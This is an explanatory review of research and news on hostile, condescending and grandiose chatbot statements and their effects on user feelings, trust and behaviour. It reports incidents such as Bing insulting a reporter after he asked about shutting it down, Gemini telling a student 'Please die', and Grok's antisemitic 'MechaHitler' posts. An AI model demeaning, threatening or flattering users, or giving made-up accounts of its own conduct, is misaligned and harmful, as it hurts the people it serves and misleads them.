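# How insulting or grandiose chatbot statements change user trust, belief and behavior

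## What counts as an insulting or grandiose chatbot statement

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies tune these systems to be polite and helpful, and they usually are. Occasionally, a chatbot insults or talks down to its user, or presents itself as superior, conscious or even divine. A few such outputs have made international news. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how rude or boastful machines affect the people who interact with them.

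Everyday words such as "rude," "toxic," "arrogant" and "unhinged" overlap too much to be useful for comparing studies, and three narrower terms for chatbot statements work better. A hostile statement insults, threatens or demeans the user. A condescending statement treats the user as less capable or knowledgeable, without openly insulting them. A self-aggrandizing, or grandiose, statement exaggerates the chatbot's ability, importance or nature. The table applies these terms to an invented situation in which a user asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row of figures. It also includes three replies that belong to other categories.

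| Kind of statement | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Hostile | "Only an idiot could have written this formula." |
| Condescending | "Let's not get into how formulas work, you'd only get lost. Just paste this one in." |
| Self-aggrandizing | "I do not make mistakes with numbers. I grasp them in a way no accountant ever will." |
| Blunt but accurate criticism | "This is wrong. It skips the last row, so your total is off." |
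| Factual error | "The formula is correct and covers every row." |
| Sycophancy | "What an elegant formula! You clearly have a gift for this." |

Blunt criticism can sting, but it addresses the work, and the user can check it and fix the mistake, whereas hostility attacks the person. One reply can do both. If a user's formula leaves out the last row, "only an idiot would skip the last row" is an insult that contains a correct diagnosis. Experiments that compare rude with polite feedback therefore have to keep the diagnosis the same in both versions to separate the effect of tone from that of content. A factual error need not involve any judgment of the user or the chatbot. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, looks like the opposite of hostility, but it combines easily with grandiosity. For example, a chatbot that tells a user "you alone have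 awakened my mind" flatters both the user and itself.

Some statements are hard to classify. A chatbot that correctly says it can multiply large numbers faster than a person is not exaggerating. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a chatbot's claim to be conscious counts as grandiose here when the chatbot presents it as settled. A user who asks for a comic roast will get hostile wording and may well enjoy it. A statement that demeans a third person or a whole group, but not the reader, falls outside the definition of a hostile statement unless the reader belongs to that group.

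### Feeling, stated trust, reliance and belief

Studies of these statements measure different outcomes, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them. Feeling covers mood and emotion, such as hurt, fear, anger or amusement. Stated trust is how far people say they trust the system when asked. Reliance is whether they act on its output. Belief is what they hold to be true afterwards about the world, themselves or the chatbot.

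Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of her home-office cost she can deduct from her taxes. The chatbot gives a figure and adds that anyone who had bothered to read the form would know it. She is annoyed, and in a survey she rates her trust in the chatbot two out of seven. She then copies the figure into her return, because the deadline is midnight and she has nobody else to ask. Her mood and stated trust have fallen, but her reliance on the chatbot hasn't changed. She may believe the figure is right or may only hope so. A researcher who saw only the survey would conclude that the insult had put her off the chatbot, but would conclude that it had no effect if they saw only the tax return. A drop in reliance wouldn't necessarily have been bad, since if the figure was wrong, she would have been better off if the insult had led her to ask an accountant.

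After the first week of testing the chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft reported in a post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. This figure measures approval but doesn't show how many testers believed the answers or acted on them.

### Four public incidents

The first widely known case of the LLM era also came from the Bing chatbot. In February 2023, Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was trying it out when its replies became hostile. According to Fortune (2023), the replies first complained about unflattering news coverage, then denied any errors, then accused him of spreading falsehoods, and finally compared him to Hitler and Pol Pot as "one of the most evil and worst people in history." In a segment on WFAE (2023), a US public radio station, O'Brien read out further insults about everything from his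 teeth and posture to his height. The insults began only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down because so many of its answers were inaccurate. O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but its tone still took him aback, which makes the episode a small real-life example of an emotional reaction that conflicts with a person's beliefs.

Microsoft's post on the first week of testing did not discuss O'Brien's exchange, but it offered an explanation for replies that strayed from the intended tone. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's own messages. The company added that this took "a lot of prompting," so most people would not run into it. O'Brien's conversation was long, but the explanation about tone fits it less well, because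 a question about shutting down a faulty product is a challenge rather than an insult the model could copy. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. It announced a cap of 50 chat turns, as reported in B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot*, and a later Microsoft update set the limit for any single conversation at six turns, which the company intended to raise again. The same update let users choose between "Precise," "Balanced" and "Creative" replies.

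The Gemini case of November 2024 is harder to explain, because nothing in the conversation seems to have led up to it. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for homework about the challenges aging adults face, with his sister next to him. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reproduces the reply, which addressed him as "human," told him that he was not special, important or needed, called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe," and ended with "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day, and his sister said she had not felt such panic in a long time.

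Google called the message an example of the "non-sensical" responses LLMs sometimes give. It acknowledged that the message violated its policies and said that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. In a statement on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, the company said that the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was disabling further sharing or continuation of that conversation. This does not explain how the chatbot came to produce the message. The message was fluent and intelligible, so "non-sensical" can only mean that it did not follow from what came before. The cause has not been established. Some people on Reddit suspected that a user had manipulated the chatbot into producing the text, but Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer when CBS News asked whether such manipulation was possible.

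Both of those cases were private conversations with one reader, on systems that companies have long since replaced. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, after an update that Musk had advertised as a significant improvement, its posts began referring to it as "MechaHitler," a character from the video game Wolfenstein. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) documents several other posts. One linked a woman in a video screenshot to an X account, called the account holder a "radical leftist," and accused that person of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR found that what appears to be the same video was online as early as 2021. Other posts singled out the account's surname as Jewish, repeated antisemitic stereotypes, and recommended Hitler as the man to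 deal with "anti-white hate." When users objected, Grok's replies included the condescending "truth ain't always comfy."

Most of this output demeaned third parties, and only some of it was hostile in the narrow sense of attacking the user. It still drew a larger reaction than the earlier cases. A Turkish court blocked access to a series of Grok messages that it said had insulted President Erdogan and Islamic values, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians.

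There are two accounts of the cause. NPR's report points to a line that xAI had added over the preceding weekend to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any conversation. The line told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it that Tuesday. A few days later, xAI published its own findings, which are described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company blamed a separate update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, starting at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI used ablations (removing parts of a system to see which ones cause a behavior) to trace the fault to a few lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct," and that it should reflect the tone of the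 post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

The later account deserves more weight because it rests on tests, although xAI ran them on its own product and had an interest in finding a cause it could delete. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which echoing alone does not explain well. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI first took down posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok posts it. xAI then removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt.

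The most recent of the four incidents is also the least certain. In early October 2026, a TikTok user called The Dreadful Studio posted footage of a job interview with an AI avatar in which he answered every question in gibberish. *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the avatar as saying "This is an absolute waste of my time" and reports that it suggested the man was either having a breakdown or unable to speak English. The avatar scowled whenever it spoke and smiled whenever he did. *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, from technology critic Mark Hurst's newsletter Creative Good, adds the lines "This is pathetic" and "I am done." The lines are hostile, and the complaint about wasted time is also slightly self-important because it implies that the software's time is valuable.

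No vendor is known to have explained the behavior or announced a change. Hurst argues that the technology industry now programs machines to show contempt for users, but this is an opinion about motive that the footage can't confirm or refute. Hurst also recalls an earlier clip in which a different AI interviewer repeated a candidate's nonsense back to him, so not all interview software behaves like the scowling avatar. The footage is also unconfirmed. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) investigated another AI interview video from the same month, whose creator said it was a parody, "staged but not scripted". The interview was fake, but the AI's replies were real. The gibberish clip could have been made in a similar way. If so, the avatar's lines would still be real chatbot output, but no employer would have used them with an applicant.

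### How such output arises, and how often

An LLM produces a reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and the text it learned from includes a lot of abuse. Speaking to NPR about Grok, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that developers first train these models on unfiltered online data, so toxic language can be drawn out of them. Further training suppresses most of it, but the incidents suggest several ways it still gets through.

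One cause is imitation. If a conversation is already angry, an angry reply is a likely continuation, and both Microsoft and xAI named the copying of tone as a cause. This happened before LLM chatbots too. In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours of its release. Role-play works in a similar way, except that the user or operator supplies a character and the model fills in what that character would say. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok along these lines in July 2025. Instructions can also be a cause, even when they look as harmless as "keep it engaging" in the Grok case. An interviewer avatar told to be strict with time-wasters might produce something like the October footage, though nobody has shown that this is what happened. The last possible cause is a fault in training or filtering. Commentators proposed roughly this for Gemini,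 but without evidence that would distinguish one fault from another.

A chatbot's own account of its behavior does not help distinguish between these causes. Grok first posted that "MechaHitler" was "pure satire" and some days later that it was the product of a bug. Grok produced both explanations by predicting plausible text, and the second followed xAI's public statement closely.

None of these cases shows how often ordinary users meet such output. Microsoft said most people would not run into it and Google called its case an "isolated incident," but neither gave a number. xAI reported a duration of 16 hours but gave no count of posts or readers. The Grok and interviewer episodes also produced no 2025 or 2026 figure for the rate of hostile or grandiose replies in everyday use. The closest figure comes from a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, cited by Lead Stories, in which 63% of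 2,950 job candidates said that an AI had interviewed them, but it does not show how many of those interviewers were rude.

Even very rare hostile replies can reach many people when a chatbot is widely used. If a service sent 100 million replies a day and one in a million were hostile, hardly any individual user would ever see one, but 100 people would receive one every day. Whether this should worry a developer more than a mundane fault that affects thousands depends on how the hostile replies affect the people who receive them. Rating how shocking the words look is not enough to establish that.

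## Why people respond socially to machines

The best-known explanation for why a program's insults could unsettle Matt O'Brien predates LLMs. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began to argue that people apply social rules to computers, a thesis they called "computers are social actors," or CASA. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued more broadly that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. They named this claim the media equation.

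According to CASA, people respond socially to machines that present cues they otherwise get only from each other. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, list three such cues in ordinary computers: they produce words, respond to what the user did earlier, and fill roles that people used to fill, such as tutor. Voice is another cue. In one of the Stanford experiments, participants rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. Such cues lead users to classify the machine as a social actor without noticing. This activates a social script, a remembered pattern for a certain kind of encounter, which users then follow. Afterwards, they insist that they would never treat a computer that way. Their denial is consistent with CASA, which is a thesis about automatic behavior,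 not about what people believe about machines.

Reeves and Nass thought that everyone responds socially to machines. They reasoned that the human brain evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so it cannot automatically treat a talking machine differently. If they were right, knowing how an LLM works would do little to protect people from its insults.

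In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) draw two conditions for the thesis from the writings of Nass and his colleagues. The machine has to show enough social cues, and googly eyes glued to a stapler are not enough. The user also has to see the machine as the source of a message, which rules out a phone because it only carries messages from other people. A chatbot easily meets both.

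### The Stanford experiments

Nass's group would take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and check whether the finding still held.

The most famous of these experiments is about politeness. People soften their opinion of someone when that person asks for it. Reeves and Nass gave the example of an author who phones readers to ask how they liked the book, and who will probably hear kinder answers than a stranger would. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 participants work with a text-based computer tutor. It displayed facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then showed every participant the same score, 8 out of 12, and a comment that the computer had performed extremely well. The self-praise served only to make clear which answer would be polite.

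The students then rated the computer, ten on the machine they had just used, ten on an identical machine elsewhere, and ten on paper. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that the first group averaged 5.6 on an index out of 10 and the second 4.5. Answers in the first group also varied less, as they would if people were telling white lies. Little about the computer seemed human. It had no voice or face, and its on-screen text called it "this computer," never "I." A second study, with another 30 participants and computers that spoke, found the same pattern. But with only ten people per group, a large difference can easily be a fluke or an exaggerated version of a small one.

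In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) divided 41 people into three groups to work on a task with a computer that gave each group either sincere praise, flattery or neutral comments. The flattered participants knew that the compliments had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Compared with the neutral group, they still reported a better mood, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. Their responses were similar to those of participants who believed the praise was real. Insults that people know are baseless could plausibly worsen their mood in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

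Both experiments relied on what people reported, but *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) also measured behavior. Each of 76 participants first asked a computer to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results, and half got mediocre ones. In a second, supposedly unrelated task, participants compared colors on the screen, which they believed would help the computer build a palette matched to human vision. They could make as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this task on the computer that had done their search, and half on an identical one.

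Among the people who had received useful results, those who stayed made an average of 11.0 comparisons, against 5.9 for those who moved. They also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and reported a better mood. Fogg and Nass took their higher number of correct comparisons (4.47 against 3.19) as a sign of better work, but it is weaker evidence of that because they made nearly twice as many comparisons.

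There was also some evidence of retaliation. Participants who had received mediocre results made more mistakes and were in a worse mood if they stayed with the unhelpful computer than if they moved to a different one. Fogg and Nass give no retaliation figures for the number of comparisons or the time spent, so "retaliation" here means careless work and a bad mood, not necessarily a refusal to help. The computer had only been unhelpful, and experiments in which a machine insults people came later.

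### Failed replications

For nearly 30 years, nobody repeated the politeness experiment exactly. Heyselaar did so in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and 132 participants but leaving out the paper group. The two remaining groups both averaged 5.7, and their answers varied to about the same degree. A sample of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the original effect was much larger.

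Heyselaar points out one way the experiment could have missed politeness. People now expect computers to share data through the cloud, so participants in the second room may have assumed that the first computer would see their answers. Participants would then have been polite in both rooms. The averages do not rule this out, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group at Stanford. Testing it would require a follow-up study that asks participants what they assumed.

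Related experiments had already given reasons for doubt. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, an early study of handheld computers, 25 users carried out tasks on small personal organizers or a smartphone. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, which is the opposite of politeness. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 1999 paper, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and marks it as failed. In that experiment, 107 students at a military university in Munich talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked them to rate the encounter. The students rated Pepper's likability at 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 on the tablet, and the differences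 were not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a small effect. The students may also have had little to be tactful about, since the conversation covered light topics such as pets and favorite colors.

The Stanford politeness, flattery and reciprocity experiments compared people's treatment of computers under different conditions, so they cannot show whether people treat a computer as they would treat a person. Shechtman and Horowitz tested this directly in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They had 130 students discuss by text which items salvaged from a plane crash would matter most for survival in a desert. They told some students that their partner was a computer program and others that it was a student next door, but everyone received replies from the same script. Students who thought they were writing to a person wrote longer comments than those who thought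 they were writing to a program. They also made more remarks that concerned the relationship, such as compliments, questions, commands or sarcasm, with an average of 11.9 compared with 2.8.

The script had a deferential version and a bossy one, with lines such as "Put it higher." Assertive students who believed that a bossy partner was human made an average of nearly three hostile remarks. The average was below one in most other groups, and assertive students who believed the same bossy lines came from a program did not respond with similar hostility.

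They may still have been annoyed, since people can feel insulted by a machine and see no point in answering it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, measured feelings and social behavior separately. Forty students took part in a mock job interview with a distorted voice, which the experimenters introduced as either a human or an artificially intelligent program. The voice then told them whether they had got the job. Students smiled more and filled more silences when they thought the interviewer was human. But rejection left them less excited and less curious than acceptance did, whichever interviewer they thought they had. With only about ten people in each combination of label and verdict, the study could easily have missed a difference in feelings between the two labels. The result is consistent with a machine's verdict affecting people's mood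 even when they are less sociable toward it.

### Novelty and the strength of the cues

Heyselaar argues that the replication failed because CASA holds only while a technology is new. The Stanford participants used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught, tested and commented on them was unusual. She cites similar declines with robot tutors, which at first taught children better than traditional methods but lost some of that advantage within three weeks. People who chatted with a social chatbot over three weeks also found it less likable and less intimate with each conversation. If she is right, a chatbot's insults should lose some of their force as people get used to chatbots.

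Other results fit Heyselaar's explanation less well. The people in the handheld study had never used a personal organizer before, yet they were not polite to it. Johnson and Gardner also report that in their earlier work, people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery, while people with little experience did not. They suggest that practice leads users to react to social cues without thinking. This doesn't quite refute Heyselaar, because someone can have years of experience with computers and still be new to one that pays compliments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same users as they became familiar with a particular kind of machine.

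Johnson and Gardner's experiment with 60 students shows how hard CASA can be to test. The Stanford group had found that people rated a computer more favorably when it was on their team, but experienced users in this experiment rated the computer's information lower when it was on their team. Johnson and Gardner counted this as a social response too, because people sometimes judge a disappointing member of their own group especially harshly. That may be correct, but if both higher and lower ratings of a computer teammate support CASA, it predicts very little about which will occur.

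The other defense of CASA is that a plain desktop computer no longer gives strong enough social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* uses both defenses. It predicts that CASA will apply to LLMs because chatbots are still an emerging technology and give more advanced social cues than a desktop. The point about cues has some support. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) found that all the LLMs it tested used the first person and expressed empathy and validation. An accompanying study with 1,101 people confirmed that the measured behaviors predict how human-like users find a chatbot.

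But Pepper had a voice, a face and gestures, and the Munich students still showed it no measurable courtesy. As Gambino and colleagues note, no one has defined how many cues are "enough," so researchers can always blame a failed experiment on too few. Their revision of CASA is easier to test. They propose that people who spend years with talking machines learn separate scripts for them, and then follow those scripts as automatically as the ones they use with people. Users might stay polite to people while developing a habit of giving chatbots curt orders.

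### Habit, mind or programmer

Even where people do respond socially, researchers disagree about why. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people do so out of mindless habit, because a few cues trigger a social rule and people overlook information showing that the rule does not apply. A second explanation is that people attribute a mind to the machine, and a third is that they are responding to its programmer rather than to the machine. None of the experiments described so far involved an insulting chatbot, but each explanation implies something about how a user would react to one. The table also includes a fourth explanation, the learned scripts that Gambino and colleagues propose.

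| Explanation | What it predicts when a chatbot insults a user |
|---|---|
| Mindless habit | The insult stings at once, even if the user knows that no one is there. Human-like wording makes it worse, and stopping to think about the source weakens it. |
| Attributing a mind | The insult stings more the more the user thinks that the chatbot understands or means it. |
| Orienting to the programmer | The user gets angry with the company. Learning that nobody wrote or intended the line takes much of the force out of it. |
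| Learned script for machines | The user does what usually works with chatbots, such as rephrasing the question or starting a new chat. |

Johnson and Gardner reject the second explanation because the participants in these experiments were mostly educated, experienced users who denied that computers deserve social treatment. This is a good argument against the claim that users think a desktop computer is a person. The argument is weaker for LLMs, because users may suspect a chatbot has some understanding or feeling without thinking it is human.

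Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people respond socially to computers because they are thinking of the programmer. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, mentioning one should make no difference, but the two groups responded differently. A second study, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, also found differences. These results don't rule out the programmer explanation, because a user might have a vague sense of a human behind the machine and still respond more strongly once an experimenter mentions one. In the Pepper experiment, students averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had thought about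 "the human behind the machine," so at least some of them had.

The programmer explanation is harder to apply to LLMs because usually nobody wrote the offending sentence. People can still blame the company that built or deployed the chatbot, as Mark Hurst did when he read the rude interview avatar as evidence of the technology industry's contempt for users. O'Brien's surprise fits the habit explanation better. One person can also have both reactions, flinching at the words and then getting angry with the company after thinking about it.

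### Tests with LLMs and current chatbots

The most relevant recent experiment bears on both habit and the perception of mind as explanations for social responses to machines. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, recorded the brain activity of 40 people while they received positive, neutral and negative feedback about themselves. The feedback was random, but it supposedly came from another person, from ChatGPT or from "AICA-2," an invented AI that the researchers described as capable of conscious processing. Participants rated the person as by far the most conscious and AICA-2 as somewhat more conscious than ChatGPT.

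How pleasant or unpleasant people found the feedback did not depend significantly on its source, as the habit explanation predicts. However, feedback from the supposed human was more arousing and produced a larger late brain response, of a kind that researchers link to emotional appraisal and to relating information to oneself. An earlier response, linked to attention, was larger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT, especially in participants who rated AICA-2 as the more conscious of the two. This correlation fits the idea that attributing a mind matters, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. The experiment also tested labels and short verdicts, not conversations with an LLM, hostile or otherwise.

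Labels also matter in conversation. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that text from an LLM could create more closeness than text from a person, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. This agrees with Shechtman and Horowitz's result from more than 20 years earlier: identical or even better words have less effect when people think a machine produced them. It also suggests that insults from a chatbot posing as a person would affect people more than insults from one that presents itself as AI, although neither study tested this.

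Expectations of machines and people differ in a similar way. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) asked participants how appropriate various divisions would be if a human decided, or if an LLM decided on a human's behalf. Participants considered the same division most appropriate in both cases, but their ratings of the divisions depended on who decided. People seem to carry the social rule over to machines but apply it differently. In *One size fits all?*, participants also treated robots less considerately than people treat each other, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

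Social cues still have some effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on company chatbots and again found that a conversational, human-sounding style gave users a stronger sense of dealing with someone, which in turn improved their attitude to the brand. Most effects were smaller than in 2019. Heyselaar's argument about novelty would predict this, but replications also often find smaller effects for statistical reasons. Warmer cues do not necessarily change what people do. In a student thesis, Oleksa found that they did not make participants conform more overall. Only participants who were unsure of their own judgment conformed more, and this finding was exploratory.

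None of these recent studies repeats the politeness, flattery or reciprocity experiment with an LLM, so the Stanford effect sizes are a poor guide to how strongly people respond to chatbots today. The evidence that people can have social feelings about words they know came from a program is much stronger than the evidence that they treat the program as they would a person. A user who does not answer a chatbot's insult, or who laughs about it with friends, may therefore still have felt insulted.

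Most of these experiments are also short, which could bias their results in either direction. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* found that most of the human-like behaviors it tracked first appeared only after several turns, so a brief session may miss them. But a brief session also tests people while the system is still new to them, and an insult may affect them less in the hundredth conversation than in the first.

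## What insults and harsh criticism do to mood and performance

In most of the experiments described so far, the machine was polite or at worst unhelpful. Ludlage (2026) tested a deliberately rude LLM in *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor thesis at Leiden University. The 104 participants, most of them young and well educated, each chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for about four minutes. Ludlage instructed the model to be friendly to some participants and dismissive and argumentative to the others, but to avoid slurs, threats and hateful language. Ludlage also told 44 participants that they would be chatting with another person, and slowed the replies to typing speed to make this believable. The other 60 expected a chatbot.

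Afterwards, everyone rated how strongly they had felt each of twelve emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for anger, irritability and all six negative emotions combined.

| Partner, as described | Tone | Anger | Irritability | All negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Polite | 1.49 | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| Chatbot | Rude | 2.64 | 3.44 | 2.65 |
| Human | Polite | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.79 |
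| Human | Rude | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.20 |

Rudeness made people feel worse whether they thought they were talking to a human or a chatbot. Tone accounted for about a third of the variation in negative emotion, a large share for four minutes of text. How the partner was described made no statistically significant difference to negative emotion overall, but it did to anger. Rudeness raised anger by about 2.1 points when people expected a human and about 1.2 when they expected a chatbot.

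The experiment tested twelve emotions, so one such difference could be a coincidence. It could also have missed other differences, because only 20 people were in the group with the rude "human," and 10 of the 44 who expected a human wrote afterwards that they had doubted it. The averages for negative emotion also differ in the same direction as those for anger. Knowing that a program wrote the words probably softens the reaction somewhat, but clearly doesn't remove it.

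It is less clear that tone alone was responsible. The polite chatbot talked pleasantly about hobbies and routines, while the rude one challenged what people said, because Ludlage thought rudeness without conflict would not be believable. Some of the irritation may have come from the disagreement. Ludlage also measured emotion only once, right after the chat, so we can't tell how long the bad mood lasted. Vidhay Reddy's fear after Gemini's message lasted more than a day, but that message was far more extreme.

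### A discouraging opponent

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019) tested whether discouraging words also affect people's decisions. Forty people each played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, the humanoid robot model also used in the Munich politeness experiment. Pepper told half of them things like "you are a great player" and the other half things like "you are a terrible player." The comments did not depend on how well anyone played, and Pepper used the same strategy against everyone.

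In each round, the player chose one of eight gates. Every gate displayed a reward, a penalty and the probability that a guard stood behind it. The player won the reward if there was no guard and lost the penalty points if there was one, but saw the results only after the last round. A gate's average value is the reward times the chance of no guard, minus the penalty times the chance of a guard. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 points on average. One with a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 20% chance of a guard is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points.

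A perfectly rational player would always choose the most valuable gate. Real players choose better gates more often than worse ones, but not every time. The quantal response model describes this behavior with a single number, the rationality parameter λ (lambda):

probability of choosing a gate = e^(λ × value of that gate) ÷ sum of e^(λ × value) over all gates

If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. The higher λ is, the more reliably the player picks the best gate. Roth and colleagues found that the λ that best fitted players' choices was 0.5828 for the encouraged players and 0.5064 for the discouraged ones.

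If there were only two gates, worth 5 and 3 points, the probability of choosing the better one would simplify to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2λ)), because only the 2-point difference counts. An encouraged player would choose the better gate about 76% of the time and a discouraged player about 73% of the time. The discouraged player would score about 0.06 points less per round, or 2 points less over the whole game. Given this small difference, it is not surprising that the two groups beat the robot about equally often, with 15 of the 20 encouraged players and 16 of the 20 discouraged players winning.

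Even this small difference is doubtful. Roth and colleagues report no significance test for it, and no group played against a neutral or silent Pepper. So the discouragement may have made people play worse, the encouragement may have made them play better, or both may have been worse than silence. In an earlier study, people who played the game online had a λ of 0.77, higher than either group, but they earned money for playing well and had no robot talking to them.

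A selected subgroup played a second session in which Pepper switched from encouragement to discouragement or the other way around. In this subgroup's first session, discouraged players had a λ of 0.39 and encouraged players had a λ of 0.23, the opposite of the main result. In the second session, the players who switched to encouragement improved to 0.49, but those who switched to discouragement also improved, to 0.30. Roth and colleagues suggest that the earlier encouragement was still helping the players who switched to discouragement, but practice is a simpler explanation. The subgroup also shows how much λ varies between people, since its first-session gap was about twice as large as the gap in the main result. With that much variation, a few careless players in the discouraged group could have produced the entire main result.

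The results for mood are firmer. After the game, discouraged players were less happy than encouraged ones and had liked the activity less, but they did not feel less in control. One said Pepper "kept making me doubt myself."

### An unfriendly robot that improved attention

Nicolas Spatola and colleagues at the University of Clermont Auvergne in France found that an unpleasant robot could improve people's performance on the Stroop task, in which they name the color of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. If the word "green" appears in yellow, most people take longer to answer "yellow." Researchers use this delay, called Stroop interference, to measure how well someone can ignore irrelevant information.

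*Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (Houser, 2018) reports that the experiment involved 58 young adults. According to Inverse's *Early Evidence Suggests Robots Would Make Mean, Effective Teachers*, everyone first did the task alone. One group then asked a robot questions and received polite answers, a second group received condescending answers, and a third group met no robot. Everyone then repeated the task. For the first two groups, the robot stayed in the room and watched them more than half the time. Only the people with the condescending robot improved. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* (Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this and similar experiments, reports that their Stroop interference fell.

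This does not directly contradict the result with Pepper. Ignoring a word and comparing the values of eight gates are different skills, and an unpleasant robot could conceivably help with one and interfere with the other. Spatola's robot was also condescending before the task and then only watched, whereas Pepper kept talking while people were deciding. Spatola had a group without a robot, so practice alone can't explain the improvement.

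Spatola's own explanation is vigilance. He told Inverse that the unpleasant robot may have made people more alert by making them feel threatened, and in an interview quoted by IFLScience he said that people watch a "bad" robot more closely because it is less predictable. Alertness could help with a repetitive task, but watching the robot takes attention away from the task, so vigilance would improve performance only if the first effect were stronger. Other experiments suggest that threat can help or hurt performance. In studies reviewed in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, people expecting an electric shock have done better, worse or no differently on Stroop-like tasks.

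Distraction is a plausible explanation for Pepper's effect. Twelve of the 40 players thought one of the robot's goals was to distract them. Eight of them had heard discouragement, but four had heard encouragement, and one of those four complained that Pepper "took me out of that zone for a bit." If distraction was the main cause, a friendly chatbot that keeps interrupting should do some harm too.

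Robots can also distract people without saying anything. *Impact of social presence of humanoid robots* (Koelsch et al., 2021) found that people answered more slowly on the Stroop task near a robot that the researchers had presented as competent, but not near one they had presented as incompetent. In two experiments that Cavicchi and colleagues review, people found it harder to ignore irrelevant information when a robot looked straight at them. This makes Spatola's result more surprising, since his robot also watched people. Being watched can't fully explain the improvement, because the polite robot watched its group too, and that group did not improve. Unless the result was a fluke, which is possible with 58 people in three groups, the earlier conversation must have changed how people reacted to the robot.

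### Stress without worse performance

A third explanation is that criticism helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback* (Thuillard, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Van Dijk and Kluger in which people who received negative feedback from a computer did better on tasks that require avoiding errors, such as proofreading, and worse on tasks that require imagination. The Stroop task is closer to the first type. The game with Pepper is harder to classify because players had to seek rewards and avoid penalties at the same time.

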